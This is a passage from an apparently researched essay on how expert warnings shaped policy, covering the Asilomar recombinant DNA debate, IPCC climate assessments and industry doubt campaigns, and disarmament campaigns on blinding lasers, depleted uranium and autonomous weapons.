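Cambridge Day reports that eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* claims that none of the proposed federal, state or local controls became law, but this is true only of the federal proposals.

The strictest proposals failed. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, and biologists led by Norton Zinder lobbied hard against it until Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977, calling it a restriction on academic freedom. Three years earlier, Zinder had been among those pressing hardest for the moratorium. In Washington, Senator Edward Kennedy, who had complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private," sponsored a bill for a national commission like the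 one that regulated atomic energy. He put off action in September 1977, and the legislation died in a House committee.

Scientists' lobbying was not the only reason. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, Victor McElheny, who had covered Asilomar for the New York Times, also blames hostility between the chairs of the House committee and its subcommittee. Peterson cites both the lobbying and disagreements among members of Congress. The evidence is therefore stronger for New York, where the veto followed directly from the campaign.

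Watson went furthest. He regretted supporting the pause and campaigned for years against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. These scientists' call for restraint in 1974 went against their professional interest, while their position in 1977 served it. New evidence was starting to support them, but legislators had less reason to take their word for it than in 1974.

### Why the rules became looser

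The evidence concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. At Asilomar, two British scientists had reported that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the meeting moved too fast for participants to weigh this. Experts at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed similar evidence and concluded that experimenters were very unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ by accident. Scientists were also breeding the weakened strains that Brenner had proposed. They learned, too, that bacteria and animals read their genes differently, so a bacterium with an animal gene might never make the animal's protein. NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978.

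Laboratories had also reported no escapes since work resumed, though this was weaker evidence because containment might have prevented them. But by about 1982 NIH had handed most of its remaining oversight to local institutions, and according to Cambridge Day, there has been no known public health crisis linked to the research anywhere in the fifty years since the hearings.

Fredrickson later wrote that the rules made it harder to find out how large the risks were, because they restricted the experiments that could have measured them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines set research back by two or three years at most. He thought the main fault was that the 1976 version included no clear procedure for revising the guidelines, so every proposal to relax a rule looked like an attempt to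 break it.

By 1980 some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish the committee they had asked for. By Haas's test, this looks like the behaviour of an epistemic community rather than an interest group, but the example is ambiguous because the same people also stood to gain from looser rules.

### Admirers and critics

Admirers of Asilomar usually claim that scientists acted quickly, that they acted voluntarily, and that other scientists complied. The first claim is the easiest to defend, because scientists raised the alarm before anyone was hurt and laboratories had interim rules less than two years after Boyer's talk.

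The scientists' self-regulation was only partly voluntary. They chose to pause, but they wrote the Asilomar statement the night after a lawyer had frightened them about liability, and NIH could cut off the grants of anyone who ignored the guidelines that followed. Dworkin had advised them to regulate themselves too strictly if they wanted to keep outsiders away. Compliance was good but not perfect, and worse where there were no penalties. In the early 1970s, Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had asked researchers to sign a promise of precautions before he sent them samples of a hybrid virus, and several broke it. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission, and NIH cut back his funding.

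Critics object mainly to who made the decisions. Peterson cites Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) among the works that argue that scientists used the process to keep control at the expense of democracy. The record supports much of this. The organisers chose the participants, excluded the larger questions and said openly that they wanted to avoid outside control. Dworkin, who admired their courage, still found it incredible that a group with almost no expertise in law or ethics had settled public policy in a morning.

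In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha make the broader criticism that Asilomar taught scientists to reduce public questions to the risks that scientists know best. In their view, the later fights over genetically modified crops reopened everything the meeting had left out, including the release of organisms into the environment, patents and the effect on farmers. They overstate their case when they say that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion. Berg and colleagues warned in the summary statement that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, and they deferred some experiments of more than 10 litres. It is also hard to know whether a wider meeting in 1975 would have prevented a dispute over crops that did not yet exist.

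The critics' best evidence may come from Britain and Cambridge, Massachusetts, where research continued under legal controls despite warnings that legislation would cripple it. Britain gave its Health and Safety Commission legal power over university, government and industrial laboratories, and most European governments later adopted similar standards. Cambridge passed an ordinance, and its scientists had to explain their work to people who could refuse to allow it. The city went on to attract one of the world's largest concentrations of biotechnology companies, with about 130 now holding permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says that clear local rules helped attract Biogen, which opened there in 1983. Lipson is not a neutral source, and Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies anyway. Cambridge also suffered some early losses, as Thomas Maniatis left his Harvard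 laboratory to continue his work in New York and Biogen put its first major laboratory in Geneva.

### Later meetings on the same model

Many of Asilomar's organisers returned for a reunion in 2000. The reunion's convener later wrote, in an article that the Genetic Literacy Project republished, that they agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because it stuck to safety. The convener thought a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested to settle the ethical questions that gene editing raised. Scientists have nevertheless kept using this format. In January 2015, biologists and ethicists, including Berg and Baltimore, met in Napa, California, and then called for a moratorium on genetic changes that people could pass on to their children (Hurlbut 2015, *Limits of Responsibility*).

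In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and others to Asilomar. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants. One urged developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles were much broader than the 1975 statement and, unlike it, did not match precautions to particular experiments. AI also had no equivalent of NIH, which had funded most recombinant DNA research and was ready to turn the 1975 statement into funding conditions. AI companies' later voluntary commitments had no such funder behind them either.

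Another meeting marked Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. It covered the use of AI in biology and biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had excluded. The historian Luis Campos, who helped to organise the anniversary meeting, has since written about Cambridge instead. Actors re-enacted the 1976 Cambridge hearing in the same council chamber in June 2026, according to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). Campos told Rice University in *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026) that people hearing the old arguments might well be thinking of AI.

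## Climate science and the gap between scientific agreement and policy

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, climate scientists could not reduce the danger by changing how they worked, because carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases came mostly from coal, oil and gas, and every large economy ran on those fuels. By the mid-1990s most climate scientists agreed on the essentials, but global emissions kept rising.

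### From Villach to the climate convention

In October 1985 scientists from many countries met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions. They concluded that the world would warm more in the first half of the next century than ever before in human history. According to the International Science Council, they also warned that the stable climate on which people based their investments was "no longer a good assumption".

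Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, argues that the science presented at Villach was not new. The scientists put more emphasis on facts they already had, and they were hopeful about a treaty because governments had recently made progress on the ozone layer. The findings spread because some participants promoted them afterwards, and because people who already wanted action could point to an international group.

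The three sponsors then set up a six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. One member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later said that it had "no money and no muscle". A foundation paid for two workshops in 1987, in Villach, Austria, and Bellagio, Italy, where participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. In *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, Agrawala (1997) objects that deciding how much warming to tolerate is a value judgement, which scientists had no special qualification to make.

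Some of these experts were already campaigners. Michael Oppenheimer ran the atmosphere programme at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. His account, *How the IPCC Got Started*, describes the advisory group's main achievement as giving official cover to a more activist circle that wanted a treaty. Researchers' warnings therefore began passing to campaigners within the group of experts, before any broad coalition existed.

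The public heard the warning in the summer of 1988, during a heatwave and drought in the United States. On 23 June James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that the world was warming and that this was not due to chance. He also blamed greenhouse gases, which many colleagues thought went beyond the evidence. A few days later, a conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent from 1988 levels by 2005. The figure came from a small group of energy experts at the meeting. Global emissions instead rose by about a third over that period.

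In 1989 environmental organisations from several countries formed the Climate Action Network to share information and coordinate their demands. Governments opened treaty talks in early 1991 and signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. They promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but accepted no binding limits on emissions, largely because the United States refused them.

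### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

Governments had meanwhile created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which held its first session in November 1988. Agrawala shows that the WMO's executive council had asked for an intergovernmental body in June 1987, a year before Hansen's testimony and the Toronto meeting, although Oppenheimer wrote in 1989 that the Toronto meeting had given the panel its impetus.

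The request came mainly from Washington. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had negotiated the first ozone treaty and wanted a similar treaty for the climate, so he wrote to the US secretary of state asking for action. American agencies could not agree on a reply. In 1983 the National Research Council had advised waiting for more evidence, while the Environmental Protection Agency had described possibly catastrophic effects. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The department also had a rival assessment under way and was competing for the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures.

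An official panel gave opponents of regulation more time, brought government experts into the process for the Department of Energy, and moved the EPA and the State Department a step closer to a treaty. In *Origin and Design*, Skodvin gives another reason that had little to do with Washington. When a colleague doubted that another assessment was worthwhile, Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments that their own scientists and officials had not taken part in. In Cash's terms, the six-member advisory group was credible but lacked legitimacy, and one observer compared its members to private consultants.

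Oppenheimer also reports that Bill Nitze, a State Department official, wrote to him that the US government had seen the panel partly as a way to stop activist scientists from controlling the agenda. Oppenheimer has a stake in this account because it makes his own circle look important, but Nitze had worked on the policy, and Skodvin also concludes that the US government probably wanted more control.

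The United States chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's working group on policy responses and used it to argue that there was no urgency. But the panel's first scientific report, in 1990, predicted unprecedented warming if emissions continued to grow, and governments could not dismiss it as the work of activists. Jean Ripert, who chaired the climate treaty talks, said the panel had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate.

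### How the IPCC writes a report

The members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are states, but scientists write its reports. They assess published research rather than doing new research for the panel. Three working groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. The UN's new scientific panel on AI borrows part of this design.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose among them, considering region as well as expertise. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries. A delegate can more easily defend a report at home if a compatriot helped write it. But, as Skodvin points out, a state does not have to nominate its best scientists.

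The authors then send drafts to outside experts, and later to governments as well. For the 1995 report on impacts, between 20 and 60 experts read each chapter in the first round, and for the 2021 report reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments. Authors have to answer every comment. Sceptics can comment too, so they cannot easily complain that nobody heard them. A report takes years of volunteer work, so its evidence is already becoming dated when it appears.

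Finally, delegates approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, with the authors in the room. A government that has accepted a sentence finds it hard to reject the finding later. But Agrawala, who had worked on the 1995 assessment, noted that the summaries sometimes lost credibility because many people regarded them as political bargains. In 2014 delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the charts might have influenced arguments over who should pay.

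The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments can more easily weaken or delete a finding than add a false one. This should make the summaries err towards caution. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, found that scientists had more often underestimated than exaggerated changes such as sea level rise, and attributed this to professional habits of restraint, which would produce the same bias even without government pressure.

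### Organised doubt

The Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby whose members included oil, coal, car and electricity companies, formed in 1989, the year after the Toronto conference. It and allied groups promoted scientists who doubted the warning, attacked the IPCC's procedures and bought advertisements about the cost of cutting emissions.

The 1995 IPCC report concluded that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. After the approval meeting, Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, revised its text in response to comments, as the rules required. The industry lobby accused him of political tampering, and the physicist Frederick Seitz repeated the charge in the Wall Street Journal. Seitz had once led the National Academy of Sciences but had not worked on the climate. Few readers could check whether this attack on Santer's honesty was fair.

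Some of the doubt was insincere. In a 1995 primer, the Global Climate Coalition's own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect is "well established and cannot be denied", and they found the sceptics' alternative theories unconvincing. In 1998 a group that the American Petroleum Institute had convened drafted a plan to recruit and train scientists who were new to the debate. The plan defined success as ordinary citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science.

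Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared every known projection that scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil reported between 1977 and 2003, many from internal documents, with the warming that occurred. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the projections of academic and government scientists. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change. Exxon's projections averaged 72 percent, while those Hansen showed the Senate scored between 38 and 66 percent.

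ExxonMobil says that critics misrepresent its research, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has supported campaigns against the company, helped to pay for the study. The comparison uses published temperatures, so others can repeat it. Exxon's scientists reached the same answer as their colleagues in universities, some of it in published papers, so the figures do not show that the company knew more than everybody else. They are damaging because its public statements stressed uncertainty for years afterwards.

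The dispute partly tests Haas's and Sabatier's explanations of why experts divide. The two American assessments of 1983 disagreed before anyone had proposed a target, which fits Haas's view that division starts with unclear evidence. But the organised campaign began after Toronto and grew as the evidence became clearer, which fits Sabatier's explanation.

The opponents also did more than raise doubts about the science. In 1997, before governments met to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the industry spent about $13 million on advertisements to argue that a treaty without limits for countries such as China and India was unfair and would not work. The Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement of that kind. President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, partly because of input from the Global Climate Coalition, according to briefing notes for a State Department official. The lobby won with arguments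 about cost and fairness, which more climate science could not settle.

### The leaked emails and the Himalayan glaciers

In November 2009, weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, somebody published more than 1,000 emails taken from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit in Britain. In one, a researcher wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in tree-ring data, which had stopped tracking measured temperatures after about 1960. In another, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, though both appeared in it.

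The university commissioned a review from Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant. He reported in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. He also found a consistent failure to be open, especially about requests for data, and judged a 1999 chart that used the "trick" misleading because it did not explain the change of data. Critics complained that the university had chosen its own reviewer, but a parliamentary committee also found no dishonesty, and other groups have reproduced the temperature record.

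The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciologists thought that would take centuries. The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. Here a claim had passed from campaigners to experts, whose endorsement hid its weak origin. Reviewers had queried the passage in draft. When an Indian government paper disputed the claim in late 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called that paper "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret for the error.

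The false date appeared in a chapter of a 938-page volume but not in the summary, the most widely read text, which governments had approved line by line. Critics thought this approval was the most political step, but it kept the error out of the summary, if only because nobody thought the date important enough to include.

The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, for an outside review. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall. It criticised authors who had not dealt properly with reviewers' comments or had expressed high confidence in statements backed by little evidence. It also called for a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC did not have. Over the next two years the IPCC adopted such a policy, a procedure for correcting errors, and tighter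 guidance on unpublished sources and uncertainty. It also set up an executive committee that could respond between sessions and limited future chairs to a single assessment.

Neither affair overturned the central findings, but the delay did harm. The Russell review appeared eight months after the emails began circulating, when the Copenhagen summit was already over.

### Small island states and the 1.5°C goal

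Campaigners can also influence what scientists study. By the late 2000s, most governments that discussed a limit on warming meant 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, a figure the European Union had adopted in 1996. That was too much warming for atoll states such as Tuvalu, which lies barely two metres above the sea. The Alliance of Small Island States and its supporters pressed for a lower limit at Copenhagen under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". They did not get it, but the accord included a commitment to review the question by 2015.

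During that review, experts told negotiators that 2°C of warming was not safe, and that there was less research than they wanted on the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 committed governments to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments also invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5°C by 2018. Some researchers were uneasy about this, and the geographer Mike Hulme asked whether scientists should let a political target direct their work.

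*Global Warming of 1.5°C* appeared on time, in October 2018. It found that 1.5°C of warming would destroy 70 to 90 percent of warm-water coral reefs and 2°C almost all of them. To stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. A political demand had thus led to a research question, and the research produced numbers that governments could put in laws. Days later the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider its long-term target because of the report, and in June 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal duty.

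At the UN talks in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report that governments had requested. Campaigners turned the 2030 figure into a claim that the world had twelve years left. Myles Allen, who helped write the report, warned protesters that it did not support this deadline. Such a slogan is easy to remember, but opponents can use it to declare the scientists wrong once the date passes.

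### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

Governments disagree about when the IPCC should publish its next set of reports. Small island states, the European Union and many of the poorest countries want all three working group reports ready by 2028, when governments will take stock of their progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule, according to Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026). The former US vice president Al Gore told the New York Times that Saudi Arabia was "trying to destroy the I.P.C.C." (Harlan and Friedman, 2026, *Timing of Climate Science Reports Ignites a Hot Fight at U.N. Talks*).

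The countries that want more time say that a rushed schedule would weaken the science and overload their reviewers (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Some of them sell a lot of oil and gas, but the complaint has substance. The authors only started work in the second half of 2025. Even under the fastest options, two of the three reports would come out after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). When the panel met online in early December to settle its budget, fewer than ten African countries took part, a Chadian negotiator told Carbon Brief. More than thirty had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections. The panel agreed only a partial budget for 2027, which its chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise" in Carbon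 Brief's December *Q&A* (2026). The IPCC makes decisions by consensus, which protects its legitimacy but also lets a few members hold up its work.

President Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would withdraw from the panel, according to doc.surf's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Federal climate rules depend on the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged the agency to regulate them. In July 2025, under Trump, the EPA proposed to repeal that finding, relying partly on a draft report by five researchers. The Department of Energy had chosen the researchers, who were long known for doubting mainstream conclusions.

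More than 85 scientists published a point-by-point critique within weeks, and in September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding had "stood the test of time". The Department of Energy disbanded its group, and a federal court later found that the department had broken transparency law.

The EPA repealed the finding anyway in February 2026. In its final rule, the agency said it no longer relied on the group's report and argued instead from its reading of the law and a new analysis concluding that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile. The scientists had largely won the argument about evidence, but that evidence mattered less to the EPA's new case. About twenty states, several cities and environmental groups have sued, and in July they complained to the court that the EPA had built the futility analysis on undisclosed data and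 methods. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their motion at length but calls the objection trivial and a tactic to delay the case. Earthjustice, which represents environmental groups in court, reports in *Trump's EPA Rolled Back the 'Endangerment Finding.' We're Taking Them to Court* (2026) that the agency has since weakened limits on vehicles and is doing the same for power plants.

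A similar struggle surrounds the National Climate Assessment, a report that US law requires. In 2025 the administration dismissed the scientists writing the next edition, and some of them have continued the work outside government, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). In July 2026 the administration hired a sceptic to run the project. *Trump Admin Hires Skeptic to Run National Climate Assessment* (Rotter, 2026), published on a sceptics' website, defends the choice as a "stress test" of the science. Hostile scrutiny can improve an assessment, but only if the critic's work faces the same review as everyone else's, and the Department of Energy's group had not met that standard.

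In August the administration proposed to rewrite how the 2023 assessment treats worst-case scenarios. The proposal has some basis in the science. Scientists had said that the highest emissions scenario was no longer plausible, and other researchers had complained for years that colleagues and journalists presented it as the expected future. Emissions are unlikely to grow that fast partly because renewable energy has become cheap and governments have adopted climate policies, so dropping the scenario does not refute the link between emissions and warming. Trump nevertheless posted that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier science. *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell, 2026) found that it had not. Experts have also questioned whether the proposed amendment is objective and follows the government's own rules for such assessments,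 according to *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (Climate.us, 2026).

### Whether agreement was enough

If expert agreement drove policy, governments should have acted more firmly as the IPCC became more certain. The record does not show that pattern:

| Report | IPCC on human responsibility for warming | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear proof unlikely for a decade or more | Convention without binding limits, 1992 |
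| 1995 | "Discernible human influence" | Kyoto Protocol, with binding limits for industrial countries, 1997 |
| 2001 | Main cause of recent warming, "likely" | The United States rejected Kyoto, 2001 |
| 2007 | "Very likely", over 90 percent | No binding treaty at Copenhagen, 2009 |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely", over 95 percent | Paris Agreement, in which each state sets its own target, 2015 |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" | Call to move away from fossil fuels, Dubai, 2023 |

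Governments accepted binding limits when scientific statements about climate change were still cautious, and moved to voluntary targets as those statements became firmer. Over the whole period, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes a year to about 37 billion, according to the Global Carbon Project. Nearly every state joined the climate convention, far more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought might be enough for a norm to spread widely, but members had to do little.

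This counts against the prediction that governments adopt most of what united experts recommend, though Haas could answer that the conditions for it were never met. The IPCC avoids recommending policies, so it lacks the shared policy aims of an epistemic community, and officials who knew what action would cost were not simply unsure what to do. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether telling the public about the scientific agreement changes minds.

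The ozone layer is the best comparison. Agrawala judged that climate science in 1985 was at least as strong as ozone science was when governments signed the first ozone treaty that year. But influential governments already supported an ozone treaty, and the few companies that made the harmful chemicals could sell substitutes. No such group of governments existed for the climate, and cutting emissions meant rebuilding the energy supply. The climate talks also work by consensus, because the parties never agreed on a voting rule. Willing states could start a separate treaty process, as they did for landmines, but a landmine ban protects a country's farmers even if its rivals don't join, whereas limiting climate change depends on the largest emitters.

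The falling price of solar power made a large difference where diplomacy had not. In 2000 Germany, with the Greens in government, guaranteed payments to anyone who supplied renewable electricity to the grid. Farmers, householders and manufacturers earned income from the law, which gave them a reason to defend it. Its subsidies and later Chinese investment in factories helped make solar panels cheap. According to the IPCC, the cost of solar energy fell by 85 percent between 2010 and 2019. By then, even a government that doubted the scientists could have chosen solar power to save money.

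## Campaigns that stalled or never began

The successful campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had injured survivors, military witnesses and a government willing to host the talks. Testing whether these advantages explain the success requires a comparison with campaigns that failed and with warnings that never attracted a campaign. Campaigners against depleted uranium, for example, had sick veterans on their side but won no treaty.

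### Why some warnings find no campaign

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter compared two weapons that campaigners had taken up, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that had received little attention, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. She argued that a few well-connected organisations decide which issues a whole network works on. Political scientists call these gatekeeper organisations, because other groups take up the issues they adopt. In disarmament, the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross.

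In focus groups, Carpenter and her colleagues asked roughly forty senior practitioners how organisations like theirs choose issues. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) reports that the participants' reasons concerned the people proposing the issue, the organisation considering it, the political climate, the issue itself, and relations among the organisations in the network. When they judged particular proposals, they relied much more consistently on the last two. An expert with a sound warning could therefore fail to win support because the subject seemed to belong to another organisation, or because nobody influential knew the expert.

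Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) follows three groups that tried to get past the gatekeepers. One wanted armies to compensate civilians they had harmed, another wanted to end the circumcision of infant boys, and the third wanted to ban autonomous weapons. In a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva, she wrote that the human rights movement had given little attention to the campaign against circumcision, although that campaign included health workers, families and children's rights advocates.

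The best evidence for Carpenter's theory came after the 2011 article. According to her World Politics Review article, *The Politics of Advocacy*, roboticists had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2004, but the large organisations had mostly ignored them. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and groups that had avoided it for years quickly joined. Nobody had yet fielded a fully autonomous weapon, so new victims cannot explain the change. But this is one case, and growing public concern about remotely piloted drones may have influenced Human Rights Watch and the groups that followed it.

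Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, doubted that gatekeepers have so much control. They examined six disarmament campaigns, using interviews, links between websites and the careers of campaign staff. The same professionals kept reappearing in senior positions and steered their employers towards issues that suited their expertise. New campaigns tended to start when people and money became available, or when organisations competed to be first on an issue. Some began without the funding or political support they needed.

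Mary Wareham's career is a good example. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she assisted Jody Williams on the landmine campaign in 1996 and 1997, worked on the cluster munitions treaty for Oxfam New Zealand, and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from 2012 to 2021. But she held that last post while working for Human Rights Watch, so her career fits Carpenter's account too. The study of the six campaigns also has the weakness that Carpenter set out to avoid. All six campaigns got started, so the study can explain who runs campaigns better than why some warnings never get one.

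### Blinding lasers

Blinding lasers never had a large public campaign, yet governments banned them in 1995. By then roughly thirty countries were interested in military lasers. Armies used them to measure distances and guide bombs, but a strong beam could also disable a tank's optical sensors or blind its crew. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, write that diplomats in the 1970s had treated lasers as one of several future weapons, which seemed less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers alone in 1986, and the Red Cross took up the issue in 1989. It held expert meetings and tried to persuade governments privately instead of shaming them.

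Supporters of the weapon argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing one. The Red Cross and its allies replied that the injury was permanent, that no prosthesis could relieve it, and that people get 80 to 90 percent of their sensory information from sight. They also warned that blinded veterans would need expensive care for life. These arguments drew on the old rule against causing soldiers unnecessary suffering. Because most people dread going blind, the campaign could win support without victims to point to.

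The protocol required little of armies. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and defines serious disability as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. It does not cover incidental blindness from other military uses of lasers, so armies kept their rangefinders and guidance systems. The US Defense Department had been developing laser weapons, but in September 1995 it gave up those designed to blind permanently. US agreement was essential because the CCW works by consensus. Rosert and Sauer call the protocol the only ban that governments have negotiated within the CCW.

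### Depleted uranium

Depleted uranium is the dense, mildly radioactive metal left over from enriching uranium for reactors and bombs. Armies use it in anti-tank shells because it sharpens itself as it pierces armour and then burns. The burning leaves a toxic dust. American forces fired roughly 300 tonnes of it in the 1991 Gulf War. Some veterans later blamed it for their illnesses, and Iraqi doctors blamed it for cancers and birth defects.

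Campaigners founded the International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons in 2003. Belgium and Costa Rica have since passed national bans, and the UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on the subject since 2007. The United States, Britain and France voted against them. Governments have never opened treaty talks. In 2023 Britain and the United States supplied Ukraine with depleted uranium shells.

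Carpenter attributed the neglect of depleted uranium shells to gatekeepers such as the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and Rosert and Sauer note that it coincided with the absence of any negotiation. However, the gatekeepers may have held back because they expected a campaign to fail. Landmine injuries are easy to trace to the weapon, but a cancer that appears ten years after a war has many possible causes. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the World Health Organization both reviewed the evidence in the early 2000s and concluded that most people's exposure carried little risk, though they were more concerned about soldiers in or near vehicles that the shells had struck. Armies with tanks also valued the shells, although some countries used tungsten instead. The case is consistent with three explanations and doesn't show which of them mattered most.

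### Autonomous weapons

In 2009 four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to seek limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Only one, Noel Sharkey, was a roboticist. Jürgen Altmann was a physicist, and Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow were philosophers. The committee had expertise but little access to governments.

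In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London the following April. By November 2013 the CCW's members had agreed to discuss the subject. Rosert and Sauer found that governments almost unanimously credited campaigners with putting it on the UN's agenda. Handing the issue to campaigners was thus very effective at getting it a hearing, after years in which the academics had achieved little alone.

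AI researchers added their support in July 2015 with an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute published at a major AI conference. The signatories called autonomous weapons the "third revolution in warfare", after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and warned that they would become cheap and easy to mass-produce. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of researchers eventually signed. Like the generals who had called mines dispensable, they were criticising a use of their own profession's work, though few had built a weapon. The letter made the warning more credible, but the talks were already under way.

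Some experts disagreed with the campaign against autonomous weapons, including the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that machines might eventually kill fewer civilians than frightened or angry soldiers do. This weakened the campaign's main argument, that a machine could not tell a civilian from a combatant. Rosert and Sauer thought campaigners had borrowed that argument from the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns without asking whether it suited a technology that might improve. They recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also preferred requiring human control of weapons to banning a class of machines. That would avoid much of the difficulty of defining an autonomous weapon, although governments would still have to agree on how much control is enough.

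Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons grew without producing one. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed 15 days in each of the next two years. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. By the middle of the November conference in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

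The conference agreed to start developing rules but left open whether they would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed American and Russian opposition. Ninety-eight states are about half of the world's total, above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third, but a majority has little effect in a forum where the states with the most reason to refuse a rule can block it.

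### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

Some warnings deserve to fail, and opponents of regulation often say governments act on too many of them. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) tested this claim for the European Environment Agency. The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a plausible danger before they have proof of harm. The agency had already published a volume of case studies on warnings that governments ignored for too long. The volume's editors had invited industry to submit examples of the opposite mistake but received none they thought suitable.

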